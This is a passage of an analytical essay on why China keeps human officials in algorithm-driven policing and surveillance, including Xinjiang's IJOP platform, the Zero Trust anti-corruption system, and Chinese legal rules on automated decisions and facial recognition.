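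The view also doesn't fit where the enforcers were. Xinjiang had an exceptional number of officials going from house to house, even though secrecy there was also exceptional. If leaders kept enforcers mainly to protect themselves from public anger, they would want most of them where abuses were most likely to become public, such as in large cities with well-connected residents.

Blame can still matter inside a secret system. Even if no journalist would ever hear of a case, a county Party secretary in Xinjiang had to fear superiors, who were likely to punish letting a dangerous person go. If someone who had been cleared later attacked a market, a record showing which official had cleared them would protect the secretary. This version of the view is compatible with secrecy, though it has more to do with controlling officials than with calming the public.

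Leaders may not need an official to blame, because they could blame a supplier instead. In Henan they punished a company manager along with the officials, and in the Therac-25 case the manufacturer took the blame. One reason to prefer an official is that a software fault casts doubt on every other alert, while a rogue official leaves the system's reputation intact. The Zhengzhou inspectors took this approach, saying that the five had damaged the standing of the health code rules. Blaming the supplier of the IJOP would have been awkward anyway, because a state-owned military contractor built it.

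### Rules on who is liable

The best evidence for this view would be a written rule that makes the last person to handle an alert liable for the outcome, even when the alert was wrong, and protects the people who designed the system or set its thresholds. A pattern of cases would also support it, for instance if the authorities repeatedly punished officers, but not their commanders, for detentions that the software had recommended.

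The known rules don't establish that people are kept to take the blame. The police in Shanghai and its Pudong district want signatures and written reasons from officers, which would make it easier to find someone to blame. But these records would be just as useful for checking that the work gets done, and the tender documents don't specify who is liable for a mistake.

An older kind of rule places responsibility higher up. According to Cai, Party secretaries of counties and townships commonly sign "responsibility contracts" with the level above, promising to complete assigned tasks, including keeping society stable. Under such a contract, the local leader answers for a protest, regardless of which officer or grid worker handled the alert.

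## The view that alerts test and discipline the officials who receive them

A county Party secretary who signs a responsibility contract depends on subordinates to fulfil it and cannot watch them all at work. An alert helps because it assigns a task to a particular official, who must respond. When an official received an IJOP alert to explain a household's electricity use, the completed form described the family and recorded that the official had gone to see them. If no form came back, the supervisor knew which official to ask about it.

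On this view, the state keeps human officials in the system partly to monitor them or make them prove themselves. There is very good evidence that Chinese police systems monitor officials, but much weaker evidence that this is why officials go to people's doors.

### What the app recorded about its user

The app logged officials' locations and identities during routine data collection as well as investigative missions. This made it harder for officials to record a home visit without leaving the office, although the coordinates showed only where the phone was. The log-in code included facial recognition, which could have tied the phone to its owner, but Human Rights Watch confirmed that this feature did not work.

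Two of the recovered screens were only for supervision. One, "leader supervision", gave supervisors an overview of the tasks their subordinates had completed under each of the app's main functions, so they could presumably see if someone was entering plenty of data but neglecting missions. The other, "my score", showed officials their own progress, so they could see that they were falling behind before a superior said anything. Ordonez and Jung (2019), in *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens*, describe this screen as a chart.

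Supervisors could also use the app to assign tasks. Human Rights Watch concluded that one aim of the app was to control officials so that they carried out repressive orders efficiently. The organization also said that the IJOP was building a huge dataset on the behaviour and movements of the police, and that nobody outside knew what the authorities planned to do with it. The recovered screens did not show how the app calculated an official's score or what happened to officials with low scores.

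### Effort, loyalty and complicity

The idea that alerts test officials covers three separate claims:

- Alerts measure effort, because supervisors can see who did the work and who did not.
- Alerts reveal loyalty, because officials who secretly oppose a policy will respond differently from those who support it.
- Acting on alerts makes officials complicit, which binds them to the regime because they would have a lot to lose if it fell.

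The app directly supports the claim about effort. But measuring effort cannot explain why the state uses people in the first place, because if software made the inquiries, there would be no idle officials to catch and no need for a score.

The Party could keep human enforcers even where a machine would do the job better, in order to test their loyalty and make them complicit. It needs officials it can rely on in a crisis, such as a riot, and giving their work to a computer would not show which ones are reliable.

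### Why a distasteful order reveals more

Almost any official will attend a meeting or photograph an identity card, whatever they think of the campaign, so obeying such an order reveals little. Recommending a neighbour for detention reveals more, because an official who privately opposes the campaign has a strong reason to stall, or to find the family's explanation convincing.

Suppose that a county has 1,000 officials, of whom 800 support the campaign and 200 privately oppose it. If they are given an easy order, 1 percent of supporters and 2 percent of opponents refuse. If the order is distasteful and the penalty for refusing is mild, 5 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents refuse. If the penalty for refusing that same order is severe, only 1 percent of supporters and 5 percent of opponents refuse.

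| Order | Supporters who refuse | Opponents who refuse | Opponents among those who obey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8 | 4 | 19.8 percent |
| Distasteful, mild penalty | 40 | 80 | 13.6 percent |
| Distasteful, severe penalty | 8 | 10 | 19.3 percent |

With a mild penalty, the distasteful order exposes 80 of the 200 opponents, while the easy order exposes 4. With a severe penalty, nearly everyone obeys, so the leaders learn hardly more about who supports them than they would from the easy order.

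These numbers are invented, but Xinjiang at the height of the campaign was much closer to the last row than to the middle one. Officials who refused a mission risked detention, so completing one may have shown only that they were afraid.

Leaders can try to get around this by looking at how keenly officials obey. The Xinjiang Papers, internal files that The New York Times published in 2019, suggest that China's leaders did so. According to ThePrint, the authorities punished thousands of officials for resisting the crackdown or not carrying it out with "sufficient zeal". But Axios' *Leaked files show how mass detention of Uighurs was organized* (2019) reports that the officials who resisted worried about economic growth and ethnic tension. A loyal Party member could have raised these practical objections, so the authorities at least sometimes treated disagreement as disloyalty.

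Opponents can also fake zeal by referring more people to the police. If enough of them do, the test leads to more detentions without making it any easier to tell opponents from loyal officials.

### Uyghur police and cadres

The same order is harder for some officials than for others. A Han Chinese cadre from another city is usually visiting strangers, whereas a Uyghur officer may have to question neighbours or relatives. By the reasoning above, the Uyghur officer's response should reveal more, if the officer has any real choice about whether to obey.

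The authorities call officials who fail "two-faced". The term covers corruption and ideological disloyalty, but Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang officials use China’s anti-crime campaign to target ‘disloyal’ Uyghurs* found that the authorities often apply it to Uyghurs in official posts who want to keep up their cultural and religious traditions. The pressure has continued since the mass detentions of 2017 to 2019. In the summer of 2024, police in the city of Korla investigated more than 200 Uyghurs and judged 76 of them two-faced, according to Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang authorities target Uyghurs cadres in ‘dark forces’ crackdown*.

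The working group behind that crackdown said it would use the "reexamination method" to find people who had not fulfilled their duties. The authorities first used this method in 2016, when they searched the earlier works of Uyghur writers, artists and researchers for signs of disloyalty. A log of everyone an official had visited and cleared would be ideal for a similar search, though there is no evidence that investigators have used the IJOP's records this way.

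The term "two-faced" weakens the claim that alerts test loyalty, because it implies that an official can obey every order and still be disloyal. A good record on alerts would then prove very little. Kadir Memet, a deputy chief of the Urumqi police and the city's highest-ranking Uyghur officer, publicly backed the fight against two-faced officials in 2017. A former subordinate said Memet owed his promotion to his cruelty towards Muslims. The authorities still detained him in 2019, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Authorities Detain Highest-Ranking Uyghur Police Officer in Xinjiang Capital Urumqi*. The reason is unclear, and another former colleague guessed that he had lost a power struggle or mistreated somebody who later became important.

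A county police officer did give a reason for the detention of Qari, a police chief in Kuchar County. Qari had led the crackdown in a place called Ucha before 2017 and enforced the policies there in later years. According to NextShark's *Xinjiang Police Chief Reportedly Detained for Worrying About Dying Uyghurs*, he said at a party that many people had died in the Ucha camp, and the authorities detained him for expressing sympathy with them. He had evidently done his job for years, so an informant among the guests was more useful than a performance score for finding out what an official really thought.

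### Complicity

Taking part in repression could tie an official to the regime. Uyghurs in exile told Radio Free Asia that people rejoiced at news of Memet's detention, and one said Memet had Uyghur blood on his hands. An officer with that reputation could expect little mercy from other Uyghurs if the Party lost power. The evening meetings in Xinjiang also spread responsibility, since anyone who had joined in the decisions would find it hard to claim later that they had only collected information.

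Some activities in Xinjiang do seem to have been about participation for its own sake. The Strategist reports that the authorities made residents attend public denunciations, pledge their loyalty and join in attacks on "two-faced people". The police learn few new facts from a loyalty pledge, so the point was presumably to have people make it. But officials who receive an alert have to gather facts, so it is much harder to show that leaders had them investigate in order to compromise them.

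Complicity also depends on officials knowing what they are part of. Baimurat Zhumgay, an ethnic Muslim who worked as a contract assistant for the police in Xinjiang, stopped people in the street and collected their personal information. He told Ordonez and Jung that the job paid well and came with medical insurance, and that he did not know how the police used the data. The Chinese government denies that he worked for the police. Someone in that position could help get people detained without feeling bound by his part in it.

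Others knew and left anyway. *Xinjiang's repression of Uyghurs has evolved, not ended* (Zenz, 2026) reports that Zhang Yabo, a former police officer in Xinjiang, moved Uyghurs from re-education camps to detention centres and estimated that the authorities had interned about a quarter of the adults in his village. He resigned, fled China in late 2023 and described what he had seen. Cases like his cannot show how often complicity binds officials, because those it does bind are unlikely to give interviews abroad.

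Zhang also described the destruction of internment records. If leaders had wanted to hold officials' past actions over them, they would have had a reason to keep those records. The leaders probably cared more about protecting themselves.

### The view from Beijing

The supervisor in the IJOP app was probably a local superior. The RAND study by Rinaldi and Mei, published on 30 November 2026, focuses more on the central leadership. It examines "intelligentization", the integration of AI into internal security work. The AI platforms are a workaround for the fragmented bureaucracy partly because they are meant to give the central leadership a better view of it.

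Alerts could contribute to that, because a task with a time, a place and a named official is harder to embellish than a county's annual summary of its own work. But the record also has to reach Beijing from these regional and local systems. According to NetAskari, the "smart policing" drive that began in 2017 pushed the provincial police bureaus to consolidate their data, which would be a first step.

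The RAND argument gives the centre a good reason to want the platforms, but not to keep human enforcers. As Weber points out, officials who might falsify what they report are part of the problem for leaders who want to know what is happening in a county. Local officials are worth watching because the centre still needs them for other reasons.

Rinaldi and Mei also warn that the push for AI may create new vulnerabilities even though it is meant to remove old ones. One could be false confidence. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a system trained on a fearful population learns from evasive and manipulated signals. The argument is about the public, but it should apply to frightened officials too. A dashboard may show every mission as complete whether the officials investigated carefully or picked the first answer on the menu.

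### Ordinary targets and what they produce

Chinese officials work under scores and quotas in many jobs that have little to do with loyalty. The Shaanxi neighbourhoods Guo studied marked grid workers out of ten, and Shenzhen fined data workers who missed residents. Stephen Chen's 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, says that a cloud system in Guizhou province tracks every police officer's movements and reports their status live. The "my score" screen therefore looks like an ordinary management tool that the developers added to an unusual system.

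Alerts meant to test loyalty would probably look different. Supervisors might send some just to see how officials reacted, or punish a missed detention much more heavily than a missed data entry. When officials are sent to find someone already in custody, disconnected databases are a more likely explanation than a test with a known answer.

Targets also distort the work they measure. Rural cadres who invented household records and grid workers who reported trivia were doing what their appraisals rewarded. In Xinjiang, the consequences could be much worse. Zenz reports that in early 2023 local authorities received orders to enforce quotas for short-term detentions of Uyghurs, for infractions as minor as missing a state ceremony or owning fitness equipment. Officials already typically asked about exercise equipment on home visits when Human Rights Watch published its 2019 study.

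A quota like this tests obedience but measures loyalty poorly, because an officer who believes in the campaign and one who just wants to keep a job will both find enough people to fill it. Zhang, on whose testimony the account rests, also saw local officials hide the true extent of the detentions. If they were hiding it from their own superiors, the reporting system was failing to do its job.

### Zero Trust

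The Party can also use AI to watch officials without sending them on home visits. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal control bodies developed a system called Zero Trust to detect corruption. According to Dailymotion, it could cross-reference more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It looked for unusual increases in officials' bank savings and for suspicious property transfers, land purchases, construction projects and demolitions.

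The system then calculated the probability that an official's action was corrupt and alerted the authorities if it passed a set threshold. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2019), a computer scientist on the project said that a superior could then talk to the official before they made bigger mistakes. Here, too, a person decided how to respond to the alert.

Chen reported that by early 2019 Zero Trust had helped to catch 8,721 officials, although it covered only 30 counties and cities. That is an average of about 290 per county or city. The places it covered, such as Mayang County in Hunan, were relatively poor and far from the centres of power, so the most powerful officials had little to fear from the trial.

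Even so, local officials in many areas had decided to shut Zero Trust down, according to *Chinese Officials Are Shutting Down AI For Corrupt Detection* (Harin, 2019). That article and the other accounts of Zero Trust all summarise the South China Morning Post, so the story depends on one newspaper's sources.

If the report is right, local governments could switch off a system that threatened them, even though the Party's own control bodies had helped to build it. That would support RAND's view that the central leadership struggles to monitor its own bureaucracy. Switching off the IJOP would have been far more dangerous for a local leader in Xinjiang, because it would have looked soft on terrorism. Officials may therefore find it harder to resist a system that monitors them while they monitor the public than one aimed openly at them. This would be an advantage of monitoring officials through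 alerts, but there is no evidence that anyone designed the IJOP for that purpose.

The Party still uses data and AI to look for corrupt officials directly. In January 2025, Xi called for more anti-corruption tools, and the Party's top corruption watchdog stressed the use of big data. That same month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets, after AI flagged possible misconduct in the bidding for several public projects. Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes from bidders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. A local investigator said there were too many tenders for people to look at every project.

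The Zhejiang system works rather like an investigative mission turned on the government. Xiong writes in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* that when the system issues a warning, the department concerned has to respond and report back. The system also sends officials automatic reminders about integrity at each important stage of the bidding. Feng later admitted that he had been quite worried because he knew his actions would leave data showing risks and contradictions, but he took the bribes anyway.

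## The view that people are kept as a check on automated coercion

The fourth explanation for keeping people is that China's leaders do not want coercion to run without human approval, so they leave officers and cadres between the software and the public. For this to be true, officials must sometimes stop a case, and their superiors must want them to be able to. An official who follows up every alert for fear of a low score is a poor safeguard against bad alerts.

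That approval could protect the public or the leaders. Suppose a camera platform matches a shopper to a fugitive with a similar face, and the officer who arrives sees that it is the wrong man and lets him go. The officer has acted as an error check by correcting the machine's mistake. Now suppose a provincial leader has taken over the platform and uses it to order the arrest of rivals. An officer who refuses acts as a control check by denying that leader the use of state force, which most benefits the people who were in charge before.

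A government can want error checks without wanting control, or the reverse. Chinese law provides for error checks in some cases. Chinese leaders talk more about control, but they seldom connect it to the officers who answer alerts.

### Penalties and electronic evidence

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) contains the clearest duty to look at what a machine has recorded. It covers fines and other penalties that government agencies impose without a criminal trial. The law dates from 1996, and the current text took effect on 15 July 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*.

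Article 41 deals with electronic monitoring equipment, such as cameras. An agency has to mark the equipment clearly and publish its locations. It must also review what the equipment records, and it may not use an unreviewed recording as evidence for a penalty. Other articles put people at later stages:

- Qualified officers, normally at least two, carry out the enforcement (Article 42).
- The agency tells the person the facts and reasons, hears their defence, and may not increase the penalty because they defended themselves (Articles 44 and 45).
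- The official in charge of the agency examines the results of the investigation and decides. In complicated or grave cases, the agency's leaders decide together (Article 57).
- Some decisions need a legal review first, for instance if a major public interest is involved (Article 58).

The review required by Article 41 covers only whether the recording is authentic, clear, complete and accurate, not whether the suspicion is correct. The article also doesn't specify that a human must do the reviewing. But Articles 42 and 57 would still require people in the process, so the law seems to leave little room for the plan in Zhangjiang, the Shanghai town that wanted its platform to deal with illegal parking without an officer on the spot. Even for a fine of 200 yuan or less, which an officer can impose immediately, the officer must show identification and fill out a form.

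These rules bind the police when they impose penalties, because the law treats administrative detention as a penalty. The police also have their own statute, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations of Public Security Administration* (2025), whose procedures may differ in places. Under that statute, someone who leads a crowd that disrupts order at a railway station faces 10 to 15 days in detention. If the police combine several detention penalties, the total may not exceed 20 days.

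Enforcement of the procedural rules depends mostly on the person penalized challenging the decision. The written decision must explain how to request reconsideration or sue, and a serious and obvious breach of procedure makes the penalty invalid. But the court that hears the case answers to the same Party commission as the police.

The larger gap is that most of what follows an alert is not a penalty. An official who visits a home or asks about a journey is still gathering information, and Article 41 does not require anyone to check the alert beforehand. Different rules apply if the police suspect a crime, but the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* finds no dedicated Chinese legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. It also reports that training for users of these systems is neither mandatory nor systematic.

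Officials in Xinjiang described the camps as training, which would put them outside a law on penalties. The law on administrative detention also did not restrain the neighbourhood committee that gave a teenager a three-year "sentence" for using a file-sharing app, which is more than fifty times the 20-day limit in the current police law.

### The right to refuse a machine's decision

The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) goes further on paper. If an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, Article 24 lets that person demand an explanation and refuse a decision made "only through automated decision making". Article 73, in the text on China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse and evaluate someone's behaviour,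 interests, finances, health or credit, and then making a decision.

Xixin Wang, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this right holds against the state as well as companies. In a chapter on China in the Italian Journal of Public Law (2026), Wang reasons that Article 33 applies the law to state bodies unless special provisions override it, and none of those provisions mentions automated decisions. Article 24 should therefore bind the police. Wang also writes that the law leaves "automated decision-making" undefined. Article 73 does define it, but there is still no national definition of an automated *administrative* decision.

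A resident would find this right hard to use against the police. People can only refuse a decision they know about, and Articles 18 and 35 let state bodies withhold notice when the law requires confidentiality or when giving notice would hinder their duties. In those cases, Article 45 also removes the right to see the data. The police could also argue that an alert that only prompts a visit is not a decision.

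The word "only" is a bigger problem, because a decision is no longer purely automated once an officer approves the software's recommendation. Article 24 sets no standard for how carefully the officer must review it, so an officer who approves every recommendation would probably satisfy the law. The law therefore gives the police a reason to keep someone in the process, even someone who never rejects anything.

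Other officials do most of the enforcement against state bodies that break the law. Under Article 68, a higher-level body or a data protection authority orders the body to correct a breach and disciplines those responsible. Article 50 allows people to sue if a body rejects their request to exercise their rights. But Xixin Wang reports that no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision. Wang calls the red codes in Henan the most notable case of public accountability in this area, and says the light punishments left the impression that the law was more or less powerless against the state.

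### Judges and face matches

China's firmest commitment to human decision-making applies to judges. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields* (2022) bar AI from deciding a case in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI results only for reference and can stop using the technology at any time. Article 5, which protects the judge's authority, also makes whoever made the decision ultimately responsible for it.

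The opinion is addressed to courts and does not bind the police. It could affect them indirectly, since a prosecution based on an alert would eventually come before a judge. But many people affected by alerts never reach a court, including those who are visited by an official or detained by the police for a few days.

Rules on facial recognition are more closely related to police work. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Ministry of Public Security approved, took effect on 1 June 2025. Article 10 restricts using a face scan as the only way to verify identity when another method would work, and requires an alternative for anyone who objects.

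Article 10 covers only identity verification, which Article 19 defines as comparing one face with one stored record, as when someone logs into an app. Searching a crowd for people on a watch list compares one face with many records, which the measures call identifying a specific individual, so Article 10 does not guard against false matches in those searches. It would not have applied to the platform in Beijing's Haidian district that compared pedestrians with blacklists, and no other article requires a person to check a match before the police act on it.

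The measures do contain some general limits. Cameras with facial recognition in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. An organisation that stores 100,000 people's facial information must register with the cyberspace authorities. The text does not exempt the police, but it makes several exceptions for cases covered by other laws. The cyberspace authorities and the police share responsibility for inspecting compliance, so the police help supervise a technology that they use heavily themselves.

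| Rule | What it requires of a person | Does it bind the police? | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative Penalty Law | Officers carry out penalties and a responsible official decides; the agency must review recordings | Yes, for penalties, including short detentions | The agency, or a court if someone challenges the penalty |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Some human part in a significant decision, if the person affected refuses a purely automated one | Yes, on Wang's reading | Higher-level bodies, data protection authorities and courts |
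| Supreme People's Court opinion | A judge decides every case | No | The courts |
| Facial recognition measures | No human check of a match | No general exemption, but several exceptions | Cyberspace authorities and the police |

All four texts date from 2021 or later. Human Rights Watch examined a version of the IJOP app from November 2017, so Xinjiang's officials were already following up alerts before these rules existed. The older version of the Administrative Penalty Law was in force then, but the app's questions about petrol and front doors do not look like steps towards a fine. Legal requirements may help to explain why a police force keeps people in the process today, but they poorly explain why the designers in Xinjiang included them.

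### What officials mean by control

Official texts on AI have stressed control since 2017, when a State Council plan called for the technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable". ASPI argues that safety here mainly means the safety of the regime. The Party has made AI safety part of its Comprehensive National Security Concept, a framework that treats political, economic, technological and social risks as one security problem.

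Chinese authorities can specify a human check in detail when they want one, as a 2025 national standard for generative AI shows. According to ASPI, companies must manually sample at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and at least 96 percent of the sample must comply with the content rules. If they use automated sampling, the required share rises to 98 percent. The four rules in the table set no comparably precise requirement for checking a police alert. The content standard is also designed to protect the Party from what a model might tell the public, and it doesn't protect people from what a model might tell the police about them.

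The Party has also asserted control over police cameras, but at the level of institutions. State Council regulations on public security video systems took effect on 1 April 2025, with the stated aims of maintaining public safety and protecting privacy. According to a University of Vienna summary, they require the Party to lead the management of these systems and the systems to follow Party policies. A county police chief could meet these requirements with a camera network that ran by itself, as long as the Party decided its purpose.

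In talks with the United States, Xi Jinping used a phrase that sounds closer to the idea of a person approving each arrest. When he met Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports. Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) has the longer version in its headline. According to China's account of the talks, Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the call for human control in November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

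These statements were about AI in general, in talks between two governments. They do not mention police alerts or specify which human should have control. In Xinjiang, the checkpoint officer's screen showed an instruction to arrest someone immediately. That system was under human control in one sense, because human leaders had built it and could change it, and this would be true even if the officer had no say at all.

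Officials tend to present the combination of people and machines in policing as more effective rather than more restrained. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes the government's vision as a fusion of human and machine responses that would make domestic security more robust. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang's annual report to the legislature presented AI as a quick way to modernise "social governance", the official term for managing society and containing unrest. The police maxim that Weber reported, "digital assistants, not digital deciders", reserves decisions for people, but the officers who defended the human role argued that machines are bad at emotional intelligence and at handling a complex crisis.

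Online censorship is a useful comparison because software already does much of the work. ASPI reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people for the political and cultural judgement that algorithms lack. It expects technical progress to reduce that need. This forecast suggests that the authorities do not keep human censors as a check on the software, since they would still need that check after the software's political judgement improved.

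### Why a ruler might prefer machines

The view that people are kept as a check on automated coercion assumes that leaders are safer with people in the system. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the American law professor Matthew Tokson argues instead that automated enforcement strengthens authoritarian rulers because they no longer have to win the cooperation of large numbers of people.

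An autocrat with a conventional police force has to recruit officers, pay them and persuade them to keep obeying. Even a local strongman depends on subordinates who could change sides. If machines do most of the policing, the ruler has to keep far fewer people loyal. Tokson writes that, at the extreme, one person commanding an automated force could dominate an area without any human allies.

Machines also don't have scruples, so an automated system would have followed its orders where South Korean soldiers showed restraint in 2024. That year, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed soldiers back. The soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman seized one soldier's rifle, he wrested it free and aimed it at her, but he retreated after she asked whether he felt no shame.

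Even people who obey a regime can embarrass it, because they remember what they saw. Tokson argues that full automation could remove the whistleblowers who document abuses. Machines can also watch an area around the clock more cheaply than officers can, and they do not lose concentration or fear for their safety.

China's experience supports much of this. In Xinjiang the authorities had to punish thousands of reluctant officials, and outsiders learned much of what they know about the camps from leaked Party files and witnesses such as the former police officer Zhang Yabo. If machines had done the same work, the leadership would have had fewer officials to discipline and fewer witnesses to worry about.

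But automation also creates evidence. The code of the IJOP app revealed rules that no official had explained in public, and the Urumqi police database contained records of decisions that might otherwise never have been written down. A fully automated system would have fewer human witnesses but could have much more complete logs, and a single leak could expose more cases than any one officer ever saw.

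Software can also make officers less likely to refuse orders, even when it doesn't replace them. The officers who stopped Nur's family at the Urumqi checkpoint did not know why the system had flagged the family. An officer who doesn't know the reason for an order has less to object to. Splitting a detention into a list, an alert, a visit and an evening meeting has a similar effect, because nobody involved has to feel responsible for all of it. Leaders may therefore gain part of the advantage Tokson describes long before robots can make arrests.

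South Korea is also an imperfect guide to China. The soldiers there faced legislators in front of cameras in a democracy, and an officer who thought the president would lose had good reason to hold back. In Xinjiang, a cadre who spared a family acted alone and risked detention. Tokson's argument should matter most to Chinese leaders in a crisis on the scale of 1989, when large numbers of officers might have to use force against crowds they sympathised with. An ordinary visit about a phone number tests their loyalty much less.

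### The risks on each side

A ruler therefore has to compare people who may disobey with technology that may fail or come under someone else's control. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 officers to clear a square and needs at least 600 to obey. Each officer has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The alternative is an automated force with a 1 percent chance of breaking down or being under a rival's control that day.

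| Force | Average share lost | Chance that the operation fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers who decide separately | 5 percent | Practically zero |
| Officers who all obey or all refuse | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| One automated system | 1 percent | 1 percent |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the choice depends on whether officers decide separately. The machine loses the smallest share of its strength on average, but it fails all at once. Officers who decide separately are the safest choice, because about 50 refuse and the other 950 carry on. If officers follow one another's decisions, the machine has the advantage.

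The Party tries to stop its enforcers from acting together by scoring them individually, encouraging them to inform on one another and hunting for "two-faced" officials. These methods make a collective refusal harder to organise, which reduces what the leadership would gain by replacing people with machines. Tokson's argument is therefore strongest for a ruler who has not divided and frightened the police.

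If officers had to approve everything the machine does, and all followed the same lead, the operation would fail whenever the officers refused or the machine failed. That would happen 5.95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.99), which is more often than with either one alone. Requiring approval helps the old ruler only if a rival has captured the machine, because the old ruler then wants the officers to refuse.

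Capture has already happened in China on a small scale. If the Henan inspectors' account is right, the two officials behind the red codes acted without authorisation from above, and three other people carried out their decision. People were involved at every step, and none of them is known to have refused. Healthy people received red codes, so the error check failed. The control check also failed, because subordinates followed leaders who were exceeding their authority.

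Suppliers are another possible source of capture. Xixin Wang writes that Chinese agencies typically develop their algorithms with private technology companies, as they did with the health codes. Stephen Chen's July 2022 article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reports a Chinese law professor's warning against "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". The Supreme People's Court said that AI by then had a role in every verdict. The warning was about courts, but a police force that relied on a company to rank its suspects would have a similar problem.

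Tokson, who has American sheriffs in mind, also expects local officials with an automated monopoly on force to be tempted to enrich themselves, since few people would be left to watch them. Beijing already struggles to monitor its counties, and it could worry more about a county leader with an obedient automated force than about one with 200 police officers who gossip and file complaints.

Fragmentation currently limits the damage a takeover could do. China has no central infrastructure for government data, as Xixin Wang notes, so somebody who took over one city's platform would not control the next city's. Nobody seems to have planned this as a protection. The central government has been trying since 2016 to make agencies share their data. If it succeeds, the combined system would be more useful but also more worth capturing. That added risk could be one of the new vulnerabilities that Rinaldi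 and Mei warn about in general terms.

If the leadership kept people mainly to prevent capture of the system, it would also assign them to review thousands of alerts at once or approve changes to the watch lists, where they would be best placed to notice a hijacking. A cadre who visits a family sees only one case, and an order from a hijacked platform would look like any other order. Requiring two trusted officials to authorise any mass change would protect the leadership more than even a very large number of home visits. The need to prevent capture could explain some approvals near the top of the system, but it explains very little about why enforcers visit homes.

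### Checks by design and by accident

Any person in the chain may stop a bad case, whatever the reason for putting them there. The IJOP's electricity form lets officials close a case at the door, but that doesn't show that its designers were worried about coercing innocent people. They could have just wanted to save police time.

A human role is easier to recognise as a deliberate check if the person has the authority to refuse, has information the software lacks, and can refuse without being punished. The role should also remain once the software can do the job. An official who visits a house only because a meter cannot detect what is happening inside has no reason to visit once a better meter can.

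Of the four legal texts, only the Supreme People's Court opinion explicitly passes the last test, because it reserves decisions for judges however advanced the technology is. It does less well on the test about punishment, because Article 10 supports software that warns when a judgment deviates from the norm, so a judge who disagrees with the usual result may trigger an alert. ASPI also reports that Beijing is pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

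The Administrative Penalty Law also contains a deliberate check, requiring hearings and a responsible decision-maker for the benefit of the person facing the penalty. In police work, the nearest equivalent is the ban Weber described on arrests by robots. According to Tokson, Chinese patrol robots scan faces for wanted people and follow any they find until the police arrive. A human must therefore make the arrest, but a watch list has already determined whom the robot follows.

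A human role built into the system can also work against the public. Xinjiang's 2017 bulletin had officials verify each person on its list but made deportation or detention the default whenever they were in doubt, so an official who spared someone in a doubtful case was going against the bulletin.

Whether the leniency was intended affects how long it can last, though it may not matter to the family an official visits. A police force can remove an accidental check just by automating the visit, perhaps without noticing the loss, while removing a check written into law requires someone to change the law or openly ignore it. Until then, the protection either kind gives depends on how often officials overrule an alert.

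## What happens when an official disagrees with an alert

Nobody outside the Chinese state knows how often officials overrule an alert. The nearest thing to a count covers one week in southern Xinjiang in June 2017. The other evidence is a leaked list of detainees, some local orders, an interview with one official, and the cases of a few officials the Party punished for being too lenient.

This evidence is still useful, because the four explanations for keeping people lead to different expectations:

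| Why people are there | How often officials should clear someone | What should happen to an official who does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software cannot do the work alone | Often, if many alerts are false | Nothing, if the facts support the decision |
| Leaders need someone to blame | No clear prediction | Punishment if the case goes wrong and others find out |
| Alerts test the officials | Rarely | Punishment for leniency, even if the person was harmless |
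| Leaders want a check on coercion | Often enough to matter | Nothing, even if a superior would have decided differently |

The blame view also predicts that officials who detain the wrong person will be in trouble once the public hears about it.

An official overrides the system by clearing someone the rules say to detain. The electricity alert required only an inquiry, so an official who accepted the family's explanation had carried out the task, not overridden the alert. The 2017 bulletins made detention the rule for doubtful cases, so an official in Xinjiang could override the system just by giving someone the benefit of the doubt.

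### One week in southern Xinjiang

On 19 June 2017 a senior official, apparently the security chief Zhu Hailun, inspected work on the IJOP in Kizilsu, one of four prefectures in southern Xinjiang. The official wanted the region to send data down to the prefectures and track what they did with it. From 19 to 25 June, the platform notified counties and cities of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

According to Bulletin No. 14 of the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command (2017), officials sent 15,683 people (64 percent) to "education and training", criminally detained 706 (3 percent) and put 2,096 (9 percent) under preventive surveillance. Another 5,508 (23 percent) were, in the English translation, "temporarily unable to be detained". The bulletin gives no outcome for the remaining 419 people (under 2 percent). Officials may have cleared them or lost track of them.

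Without the pending cases, there are 18,904 people, of whom officials detained or interned 87 percent. The rate varied a great deal between prefectures:

| Prefecture | Flagged | "Education and training" | Criminally detained | Pending | Detained or interned, excluding pending cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 4,156 | 92 percent |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 237 | 99 percent |
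| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 290 | 66 percent |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 825 | 46 percent |

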